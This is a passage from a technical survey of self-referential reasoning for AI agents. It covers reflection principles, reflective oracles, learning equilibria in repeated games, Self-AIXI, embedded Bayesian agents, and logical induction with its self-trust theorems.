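A reasoner that gives rain a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for every other open interval around 0.7, however narrow. But it need not be certain that the probability is at least 0.7, because 0.7 is the boundary of that range. The two principles differ only in that the introspection principle also required certainty at the boundary.

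The difference lets the reasoner assign π a probability without contradiction, but only if that probability is exactly 1/2. Any value above or below 1/2 still leads to the earlier contradiction, because the reasoner is certain which side of 1/2 the value is on. At exactly 1/2, the principle requires certainty only about intervals such as 0.499 to 0.501, and none of these settles whether π's probability is at least 1/2.

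So the reasoner is certain that its probability for π is within a millionth of 1/2, or within any other margin, but it does not know which side of 1/2 the probability falls on. The reflection principle rules out other values, such as 0.3, that coherence alone allowed.

This reasoner is not countably additive. For every n, it is certain that its probability for π differs from 1/2 by less than 1/n. If all these claims are true, the probability is exactly 1/2 and π is false, so the reasoner assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to all of them being true.

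The reasoner also cannot be certain that it is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. If it were, it could use the argument above to conclude that its probability for π is exactly 1/2, and then infer that π is false. For the same reason, the value 1/2 is stable only if the reasoner never learns it exactly. A program that could look up the stored number would lower it from 1/2 to 0. An agent that relies on approximate self-trust may also fall into the procrastination paradox, putting off a task forever because it is certain that it will do it later.

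### Why such a reasoner exists

The existence proof uses a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani about rules that send each point to a set of points, rather than to a single point. Under certain conditions, some point belongs to its own set. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take all the coherent assignments of probabilities that give probability 1 to some consistent background theory that does not mention P. Each assignment is a point in a space with one coordinate, between 0 and 1, for every sentence. The collection is convex, meaning that any average of two members is also a member. It is also compact, which here means that it includes all its limits.
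2. Send each assignment p to the set F(p) of assignments that describe p correctly up to open intervals. An assignment q belongs to F(p) if, whenever a < p(φ) < b, q gives probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b".
3. F(p) is never empty. Take a model of the background theory and let the symbol P stand for p itself. The assignment that gives 1 to every sentence true in this model and 0 to every false one belongs to F(p). F(p) is also convex, because an average of assignments that all give a sentence probability 1 does so too.
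4. Now take a series of assignments pₙ that approach p, and members qₙ of F(pₙ) that approach q. Then q belongs to F(p). If p(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does pₙ(φ) from some point on. From then on qₙ gives probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b", and therefore so does q.
5. These are the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, in its version for infinitely many dimensions. So some p belongs to F(p). This p describes itself correctly up to open intervals, as the reflection principle requires.

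Step 4 fails for the original introspection principle. The values pₙ(π) could approach 1/2 from below, with every qₙ assigning probability 1 to the claim that π's probability is less than 1/2. In the limit, p(π) would be exactly 1/2, so the claim would be false, but q would still assign it probability 1.

A graph for π shows the repair, with the reasoner's current probability for π on the horizontal axis and the corrected probability on the vertical axis. The corrected probability is 1 to the left of 1/2 and 0 to the right. The rule Θ from the semantics also gives 0 at 1/2, so its graph jumps from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, where the current and corrected probabilities are equal. At 1/2, F instead allows every value from 0 to 1, which adds a vertical line that joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

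### An oracle for programs that consult it

An agent has to predict what other programs will do, and some of them may be trying to predict it. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If both could predict perfectly, no pair of definite choices would be consistent, because the losing player would always switch. If each program instead runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

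A device that could tell whether any ordinary program halts would not help, because it would not cover programs that use the device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that does cover them. Consider programs that may flip coins and consult an oracle O, and that halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. A query is a pair (M, r), where M is one of these programs and r is a rational number from 0 to 1. O is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

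- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than r, O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than r, O answers 0.

If the probability is exactly r, O may answer at random, returning 1 with any probability. M's output probability is its probability when run with O itself. Calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

A contrary program, C, queries the oracle about which of its own two outputs is more likely and gives the other. It sends the query (C, 1/2), outputs 0 if the answer is 1, and outputs 1 if the answer is 0. A standard result of computability theory allows a program to use its own source code in this way.

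Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. C outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, C would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, making q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, C would output 1 less than half the time, so q would have to be 0. Therefore q must be 1/2. C then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

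So C gets the same value as π, but C's output really is random, whereas the reflection principle leaves a reasoner unsure about a settled fact. We can tell everyone, including C, that C outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and this stays true because C acts on the oracle's next answer, not on what we told it.

A program can use the oracle to estimate any output probability by repeatedly halving an interval. The first query tests whether the probability is above 1/2, the second whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten queries leave an interval of width 1/1024. If a query tests the exact value, the oracle may answer randomly, but the true value is an endpoint of the remaining interval, so the search still approaches it. No program can confirm with finitely many queries that a probability is exactly 1/2.

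Fallenstein and colleagues again use Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. They start by guessing the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. Their rule corrects the oracle's probabilities using the programs' probabilities, and corrects the programs' probabilities by following each program through one step of its computation. At the threshold, the rule allows any answer, as F did for π.

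The definition also covers programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2. The oracle treats the program as if it always halted and had some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5 of outputting 1.

### From oracle answers to choices

An agent can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with a single oracle query. Utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and u₀ and u₁ are the expected utilities of the two actions. The agent's designer writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent sends the oracle the query (E, 1/2) and takes the action whose number the oracle returns.

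For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer randomly, but the choice does not matter in that case. The agent never has to simulate its environment, so it can share that environment with other agents of the same kind without causing an endless loop.

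When several such agents interact, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its own choice alone. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, and the oracle supplies the randomness. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it, so the oracle determines which equilibrium they reach.

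This agent avoids the mistake of Demski and Garrabrant's money-seeking agent, which took five dollars instead of ten because it had proved a misleading conditional about its own actions. It does so by using a designer-supplied program that computes what would happen if the agent's output were replaced by 0 or by 1. In a small game, the rules provide such a program. For a real-world system, working out what "if I did this instead" means is much of the problem, and the oracle does not solve it.

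The construction also has a finite version, for a list of n queries whose programs consult the oracle only about queries on the list, at most B times each. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this list into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two options, so ten queries with at most three calls each give 70 players. In a Nash equilibrium, the probabilities with which n of the players choose option 1 give the oracle's answers. The other players are either copies, which stand in for repeated calls to the oracle, or opponents, which force each copy to match its original. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will therefore find an oracle that is reflective on the list. Like the finite lists of sentences in the supervaluational construction, this may be enough for a designer who knows in advance which programs will need to predict each other.

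### Beliefs that include the other players

So far, each agent knows which programs it faces. An agent that has to learn this encounters another circularity. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other and end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium. Their result requires each player to initially assign positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies that the others actually use.

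It is hard to meet this condition when the players have a rich set of hypotheses. Suppose each player has a list of strategies its opponent might use and works out its own best response. One player's best response may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. We need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. AIXI does not have one, since no environment it considers contains a second AIXI.

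*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example where the condition holds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy in the class cooperates until some round t or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. There is one strategy for each t, plus one that defects only after the opponent has. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies always has a best response among them. But this class works only for a single known game and leaves out nearly everything an opponent might do.

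Their general solution is the class of all strategies that programs can carry out with the help of a given reflective oracle, which includes every computable strategy. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that may not halt, so every program defines a proper strategy. A player can therefore spread its belief over a complete list of programs, and the resulting mixture also belongs to the class. The program for this mixture requires the probability it has already given to the history so far. Running itself to compute that probability would never end, so it queries the oracle with its own source code instead.

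Best responses belong to the class too. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action to any precision, but no estimate can show that two values are exactly equal, so a program that kept estimating until one value proved larger might never halt. It can instead choose an action with a query like the agent's query about E. If the values are equal, either answer gives a best response.

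With this class, Wyeth and colleagues satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for any computable repeated game. If players in Matching Pennies care almost entirely about the current round, they come to play heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian player always has a best strategy that involves no randomness. This happens because each player's values for heads and tails become tied, and the oracle breaks the ties at random.

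The players may not know which game they are in. Bayesian players can then get stuck because they may believe exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. For any computable game and any margin ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1 over time. The players need not know at the start that other players exist. These strategies are limit-computable, so a program can approach them but cannot compute how close it is.

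### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Several theorems had suggested that no rich class could work. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies meets four conditions together in a wide range of repeated games:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of actions.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.
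- For every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class always picks actions that the random one uses with more than a fixed small probability.

The oracle's class meets all of these except the one about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues show the exception with a strategy that runs through the numbered list of programs. In round t, it queries the oracle for the action program t is more likely to take, then takes the other. If program t is deterministic, the two therefore always act differently in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so none can match this strategy in every round. This strategy is on the list too. In the round with its own number, it queries the oracle about itself and takes the opposite action, so it has to act at random.

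Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different problem. If we add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff, two actions almost never have exactly equal values. Rational players would then not randomise, and in Matching Pennies they could not both play well if both were predictable. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes. They add that the oracle can make the values exactly equal, because its treatment of programs that never halt influences players' beliefs.

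That answers the theorem, but it requires more precision than any machine would have. A practical system would usually rate one action slightly higher than the other, so a designer who wanted it to randomise would have to build that in separately.

### An agent that learns its own habits

The same class of strategies also fills a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions, while Self-AIXI predicts which ones it will take. It has two mixtures, one over environments it might be in and one over policies it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as its policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

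At first this amounts to planning one step ahead. But the agent observes its own actions, and the policy mixture learns that the agent tends to choose the action with the highest estimate. The predicted future then already includes one step of planning, so adding another gives the effect of two, and so on. Google DeepMind's MuZero family of game-playing programs uses a similar process. The programs search a few moves ahead and train a network to predict the result, which makes the next search more effective.

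For this to work, the agent's actual policy has to be among the policies in its mixture. Catt and colleagues assumed this but did not construct a mixture for which it holds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it holds if the mixture ranges over all policies that programs with a reflective oracle can carry out. The agent then has consistent beliefs about what it will do, even though it is uncertain which policy it is following. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan similarly, without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

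Accurate self-prediction does not guarantee good decisions, however. Catt and colleagues conjectured that, for all reasonable classes of hypotheses, Self-AIXI would meet a technical condition ensuring that it eventually acts as well as a full planner. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this by constructing a computable environment, and a programming language for measuring how simple each hypothesis is, under which the agent never comes to act optimally by the standards of its own beliefs, even though the truth is among its hypotheses. Planning any fixed number of steps ahead does not prevent this. The language is specially chosen, so the result does not show that the failure is common, but it means a designer cannot rely on self-prediction to make a short search as good as a long one. The agents with a performance guarantee plan further ahead over time and make ever smaller errors.

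### One set of hypotheses for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI has a self-model, but it treats its policy and its environment as unrelated. Seeing what it does teaches it only about itself. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead have a single set of hypotheses, called universes. Each universe is a program that generates the agent's entire history, with actions and observations in alternation. The agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture of universes, ρ, which supplies two kinds of prediction:

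- ρ(action | history), the self-model, predicts what the agent will do next.
- ρ(observation | history, action), the environment model, predicts what it will see after doing it.

The agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule after each action as well as each observation, so its own actions can change its beliefs about the rest of the world.

A single prisoner's dilemma between two agents illustrates the effect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Our agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, both agents run a program that cooperates 90% of the time, and in the other, both run a program that cooperates 10% of the time. So before acting, our agent expects its opponent to cooperate with probability 0.5.

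Cooperating would be evidence for the friendlier universe and would raise its weight to 0.9. The opponent would then cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the agent would expect a payoff of 1.64. If the agent defected, the opponent would cooperate with probability 0.18, and the agent would expect 1.36. So the agent cooperates. An agent that learned nothing about its opponent from its own action would put the opponent's probability of cooperating at 0.5 in both cases. It would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

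This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory instead counts only what an action causes. The two agents move at the same time, so neither can influence the other, and a causal theorist would say that defecting does better whichever universe is real. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the causal approach treats a choice as an intervention from outside the world, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world, so ignoring what it reveals discards relevant evidence. Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle agents are also built on fixed points but use causal decision theory, so a designer has to choose between the two theories on other grounds.

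The two kinds of agent may also differ less than they seem to. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when an agent does not know how its actions affect what it observes, agents with and without embedded beliefs can reach the same equilibria, in the sense of best responses to beliefs that experience never contradicts. In their example, an agent gives prior weight α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. Let m be the probability, under its other hypotheses taken together, that the opponent responds to defection by defecting forever. After many rounds of mutual defection, the copying hypothesis has a weight of about α/(α + (1 − α)m). With the payoffs above, an agent that cares only about the current round will cooperate once this weight exceeds 1/2, which requires α to be greater than m/(1 + m). If m is 0.25, α has to be above 0.2. The agent then cooperates because it mistakenly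 believes that its move causes its opponent's.

The embedded agent can reach the same behaviour with true beliefs, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that it would give similar agents substantial weight from the start. Their prior gives more weight to universes with shorter programs, and a universe's program is shorter when two agents in it share code. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify the agent, 1,000 to specify its opponent, and only 1,050 to specify both together. The prior then makes the combination roughly 2⁹⁵⁰ times as likely as if the two were independent. They prove that every prior of this kind links the agent to its environment, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong, whatever programming language we use to measure length.

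### Predictions about actions the agent never takes

Meulemans and colleagues require ρ to give every finite history a positive probability, so that every action has a defined value. Otherwise, evaluating an action the agent is certain not to take would mean dividing by zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

The value can still be badly wrong. The convergence theorem guarantees that if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions approach the truth along the history that unfolds. It does not guarantee accurate predictions about actions the agent never takes. An agent might believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, stick to the routine, and never find out otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policies in any environment, there are beliefs under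 which each policy is a best response and every prediction the agents get to test comes true.

Embedded beliefs can make the problem worse, because the agent may take its own departure from routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. The money-seeking agent made a similar mistake when it proved that taking ten dollars would leave it with nothing. A self-model can predict the agent's actions perfectly and still give it bad reasons for them. Forcing the agent to explore can correct such beliefs, but random exploration can damage the agent beyond repair. Finding a safe way to explore remains an open problem.

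### A predictor that appears in its own hypotheses

The convergence theorem applies only if the agent's universes include some that contain the agent. Ordinary programs do not provide such universes, just as they do not provide environments that contain AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter found that, for this reason, an agent that plans with a mixture over ordinary programs fails to learn from certain histories.

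One remedy is to let the universe programs query a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also develop an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. It is a universal predictor, meaning a mixture over all programs of a certain kind, and those programs can query the predictor's own predictions. A query (b, r, h) tests whether the predictor assigns a probability greater than r to the next bit being b after the history h. The answer is 1 if the probability is greater than r, 0 if it is less, and possibly random if it is equal.

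The definition is circular because the predictor averages over programs whose behaviour depends on answers about the predictor itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one consistent solution, or fixed point, exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below. The fixed point already accounts for every level of "I predict that you predict that I predict", so the agent can predict others that use the same predictor without working through the levels one at a time.

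The inductor and the reflective oracle differ in what they can answer and what they allow an agent to do:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query asks | Whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above r | Whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability above r |
| Programs that may never halt | The oracle assigns the missing probability to real outputs, arbitrarily | The predictor leaves the missing probability out |
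| Priors | Different agents can have different priors | All agents have the same prior |
| Queries for each output | No limit | A limit that the program sets before its first query |
| Planning | Can look infinitely far ahead | Looks a finite number of steps ahead, which can grow over time |

The inductor is closer to how engineers build systems, because they train a predictor and then let agents use it. Its bounded queries also suit a machine better. But a designer who needs agents with different starting beliefs would have to use the reflective oracle. Both approaches assume that all agents consult the same device.

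### From the ideal agent to foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues see foundation models, the large networks behind systems such as chatbots, as a practical counterpart to ρ. When such a network runs as an agent, it predicts a sequence that contains both its own actions and its observations, so a single set of weights holds both a self-model and an environment model. It makes predictions without simulating an endless chain of other predictors. A network trained on records of interacting agents could learn the results of their mutual prediction directly.

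Comparing an ideal predictor with a trained network suggests why written reasoning might help. The ideal predictor gains nothing by spelling out what its opponent thinks it will do, because doing so gives it no new observations. A trained network is imperfect, so the extra computation may bring its answer closer to the ideal one. If so, step-by-step reasoning about other agents should help most where the network's immediate predictions are poor.

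Developers usually train a network to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that worked in past episodes. Meulemans and colleagues object that this uses the predictor only as a starting point for the agent's policy. Past episodes are a poor guide when other agents are learning too, so Meulemans and colleagues would have the agent plan using predictions of how both it and the others will change. They also expect agents built on the same foundation model to resemble one another, which might let the agents coordinate with very little communication.

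The ideal agent and foundation models are most alike in what they predict and least alike in how they learn. The ideal agent starts with every possible universe and updates exactly on one unbroken history, whereas developers train foundation models by adjusting weights on batches of separate episodes. Some theoretical work suggests that this training approximates Bayesian inference, but Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem to make a network do so reliably in a changing world, starting from a preference for simple hypotheses.

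The ideal agents' convergence theorems do not carry over to practical versions either. The ideal agents are not computable, and any practical version will probably lack the grain of truth that the theorems require. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse. The case for treating these agents as an ideal to approach depends heavily on the answer, because an agent designed to approximate the ideal may not behave like it.

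## The case for a computable learner in place of a semantics

The logicians' semantics interpret every sentence of a language at once, and the ideal agents consult an oracle whose answers already take every program into account. A machine starts with neither a complete interpretation nor such an oracle. On a third view, a designer should specify how a reasoner revises its beliefs about itself and judge the procedure by whether those beliefs improve.

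The argument for this view is that a program's beliefs about itself are largely beliefs about mathematics. The program's code and data determine what probability it will give to rain once it has computed for another hour, just as the definition of pi determines its 87,653rd digit. In both cases the program is unsure only because it has not finished the calculation. This is called logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory does not allow for it, because a coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to every theorem, including every true statement about what a halting program will output.

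Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function assigns coherent probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic, so no program can be a reasoner that does this. They leave open how to define a computable function that "learns *logically*". One idea they suggest is to stop requiring that a reasoner know every theorem, and require only that it can conclude B once it has learned A and that A implies B.

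### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a program that does learn logical facts, by treating its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 0.7. Each day the program publishes a list of prices, at which anyone may buy or sell. The exact definition needs three ingredients:

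- A deductive process adds a finite number of proved sentences each day. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a program that writes a trading rule for each day. The rule gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of all the prices so far, including that day's. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in price cannot switch a trader abruptly from buying to selling.
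- A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write its rule for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.

We measure a trader's success on day n by valuing its holdings in every world consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and worlds, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

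Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the deductive process lists the sentence, then gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

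Garrabrant and colleagues derive coherence and learning from the definition, which mentions neither. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader that never held more than one share could gain at least 20 cents on every swing. The definition rules out such a trader, so the price of each sentence must converge, whereas the probability of π in the revision theory over worlds alternates forever. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent.

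The prices can also become accurate long before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. A logical inductor learns to price "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take far longer. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A reasoner that has to predict its own future computations needs this ability because it cannot run them all in advance.

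An embedded reasoner needs the same ability to predict others. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof within its budget or does not, and has no intermediate degree of confidence. The survey presents logical induction as one way for such a program to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate while the program is still searching for a proof.

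### How a program finds the prices

Each day's prices have to take account of the traders' orders, which depend on that day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm resolves this circle in four steps:

1. List all the efficient traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program fails to write a valid rule in time, it makes no trade that day. Only the first n traders on the list take part on day n.
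2. Make a version of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each version's orders so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any world still open.
3. Combine all these versions into one trading firm, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The firm can then never lose more than $2 in total, but if any efficient trader exploits the market, so does the firm.
4. Find prices at which the firm's orders for day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

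The fourth step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous rule sending each point of a cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point, called a fixed point, where it is. The firm trades in finitely many sentences each day, so a list of their prices is a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, but never moves a price above $1 or below $0. At a fixed point, the firm trades in a sentence only if it is buying at $1 or selling at $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

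The algorithm only has to approximate the fixed point. Some list of fractions close to it keeps the firm's gain on day n below 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and the algorithm tries one list after another until it finds one that does. It can check each list because only finitely many patterns of truth and falsehood matter to the firm's orders. The firm's gains over all days then add up to less than $1, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

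This is a fixed-point argument like those behind the semantics and the oracles, but a program can carry it out because each day's problem is finite and an approximate answer is enough. The argument requires each trader's trades to vary continuously with prices. If a trader bought one share of a liar-like sentence when its price was below 1/2 and sold one otherwise, the price rule would jump from 1 to 0 at 1/2, as Θ does for π, and would have no fixed point. With a continuous trader, the rule slopes down instead of jumping, so its graph must cross the diagonal, and the crossing is a fixed point.

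### A sentence about its own price

For any threshold p between 0 and 1 and each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below p. When p = 1/2, χₙ is a dated version of π. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches p as n grows.

To see why, let p be 0.8, and suppose the price is 70 cents or less on infinitely many days. On each of those days χₙ is true. A trader can buy a share, wait until the deductive process has confirmed the price and the share is worth $1, and then buy another. It never risks more than 70 cents at a time and gains at least 30 cents on each share, so it exploits the market. If the price is 90 cents or more on infinitely many days, χₙ is false on those days, and a trader can sell shares that turn out to be worthless. The same reasoning works for any fixed distance from 80 cents,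 so the price must converge to 80 cents.

At a price of 79.999 cents, χₙ is true and a buyer would gain about 20 cents. At 80.001 cents, χₙ is false and a seller would gain about 80 cents. Even a very precise trader cannot profit from such small swings, because each trader fixes its rule before the algorithm sets the price, and the rule is continuous. A trader that buys at 79.999 cents and sells at 80.001 cents must therefore do neither at some price in between. The algorithm looks for a price at which the traders' combined order is close to zero, and it finds one in that gap. More precise traders narrow the gap without closing it, which brings the price nearer to 80 cents.

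A trader could also ignore these small differences and buy a share every day. It would pay about 80 cents each time and receive $1 whenever the price fell just short of the threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the running proportion of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, so this trader has no reliable profit either. Any efficient observer would judge χₙ about 80% likely to be true.

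If Alice were a logical inductor, and her boss made a new decision each day by reading her confidence that day, her confidence would approach 1/2. She could not tell in advance which side of 1/2 it would fall on. Later, she could work out its exact value, and her belief about that day's promotion would move towards 0 or 1. The reasoner that Christiano and colleagues describe must never learn the exact value of its probability for π, but a logical inductor can learn the exact price later, because by then χₙ is about the past.

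This solution depends on the sentences referring to prices on particular dates. The theorem does not cover a sentence about its own limiting price, which is closer to the timeless π of the semantics. The theorem also concerns an infinite sequence of similar sentences, so it guarantees nothing about a reasoner that meets such a sentence only once.

### Introspection with a margin

Logical inductors also satisfy an approximate introspection principle. Take any series of sentences φₙ that an efficient program can write down, and a range from aₙ to bₙ for each day, which may depend on the market's prices in a way that an efficient program can specify. Choose margins δₙ that shrink towards 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking towards 0, such that on every day n:

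- If the price of φₙ is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the sentence "today's price of φₙ is between aₙ and bₙ" has a price above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price of φₙ is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, that sentence has a price below εₙ.

For example, suppose the range is 0.6 to 0.8 and the margin on some late day is 0.01. If the price of φₙ is 0.7, the market is nearly certain that the price lies in the range. If the price is 0.85, the market is nearly certain that it does not. At 0.795, which is within the margin of 0.8, the theorem gives no guarantee. The proof uses a trader that buys the sentence about the price only when the price is clearly inside the range. Every sentence this trader buys is true, so it would profit unless those sentences already cost almost $1.

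The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues also gives up certainty at the ends of a range, but it requires complete certainty inside. Here both the certainty and the boundary are approximate, which allows a program to meet the requirement. The errors shrink over time, but the theorem gives no rate, so a designer could not use it to calculate how far to trust the system's report of its own confidence on a given day.

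### Trust in later beliefs

A reasoner that revises its beliefs by thinking also needs to predict what it will come to believe. Let f(n) be some day after n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the price of φₙ on day n gets arbitrarily close to the market's day-n expectation of the price of φₙ on day f(n). If a logical inductor predicts that it will soon be 90% confident of something, it learns to be about 90% confident now.

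Their self-trust theorem concerns what a reasoner should believe on the supposition that it will later be confident. Let S measure how clearly the price on day f(n) exceeds p. It is 0 if the price is at or below p, rises steadily above that, and reaches 1 at p + δₙ. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. The theorem says that, with an error that shrinks towards 0,

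Eₙ(φₙ × S) ≥ p × Eₙ(S).

Informally, dividing both sides by Eₙ(S) shows that the learner's current probability for φₙ, given that it will later assign φₙ a probability clearly above p, is at least p.

The inequality uses the gradual measure S to handle self-reference. Let φₙ be the sentence that its own price on day f(n) will be below 1/2. On the supposition that the price will be at least 1/2, φₙ is certainly false, so a reasoner should not defer to its later self, just as forecaster A should not defer to forecaster B in the earlier example. A rule with a sharp cut-off at 1/2 would require deference anyway. With the gradual measure, φₙ × S is always 0, because S is above 0 only when φₙ is false. The inequality then requires Eₙ(S) to be close to 0, which it is, because the later price will be so near 1/2 that it is hardly ever clearly above it.

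This form of self-trust is weaker than it sounds, because if Eₙ(S) shrinks towards 0, the error can be as large as the quantity we want to measure. Dividing by Eₙ(S) is then uninformative. The theorem therefore supports "if I come to believe that this action is safe, it probably is" only if the probability the reasoner assigns to coming to believe this does not shrink towards 0.

Trust in the axioms follows a similar pattern. Cieśliński and colleagues' system RKf cannot include the axiom that whatever it proves has probability 1. A logical inductor comes close to such trust through experience. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor learns by day n to assign probability near 1 to the claim that arithmetic yields no contradiction within f(n) steps. But the probability it assigns to "arithmetic is consistent", which covers proofs of any length, stays below 1 even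 in the limit.

### Whether a reasoner should think its own prior the best

A Bayesian's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before making any observations. Some Bayesians argue that a reasoner should never want to change its beliefs except by conditioning on observations, because if it uses its own prior to calculate the expected score of every probability distribution, that prior scores highest.

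Demski answers this in *Reflective Bayesianism*, which separates using Bayesian rules from believing that they are the right rules to use. Demski accepts the argument for any rival distribution that I can fully spell out, because if I thought it was better than mine, I should already have switched to it. But I can also describe a distribution without knowing the probabilities it assigns. For example, if I don't know the prime factors of a large number, I can still have good reason to trust the probabilities that a correct factoring program would give me. I should then prefer its probabilities to mine and run it if I can. Running it is not a Bayesian update, since I have observed nothing new about the world. Demski sees no justification for the rule that only observation brings information, except for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

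The objection that a Bayesian will end up with the right beliefs anyway assumes that it starts with the right hypotheses, as does the convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues. In a simple example from Demski, a Bayesian without the right hypotheses watches tosses of a fair coin and considers only whether the probability of heads is 1/3 or 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them, so if the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds are 2 to the power of heads minus tails. Because the coin is fair, the favoured hypothesis keeps switching forever. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, and the Bayesian is then almost certain of a false hypothesis, at odds of about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

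This reasoner would predict better if it stopped updating and treated the two hypotheses as equally likely, or if it added the fair coin to its list. Traders in a market can make this kind of correction. If the price of heads stayed near 2/3, a trader who sold shares in heads would gain an average of about 17 cents per share, even with no theory of the coin.

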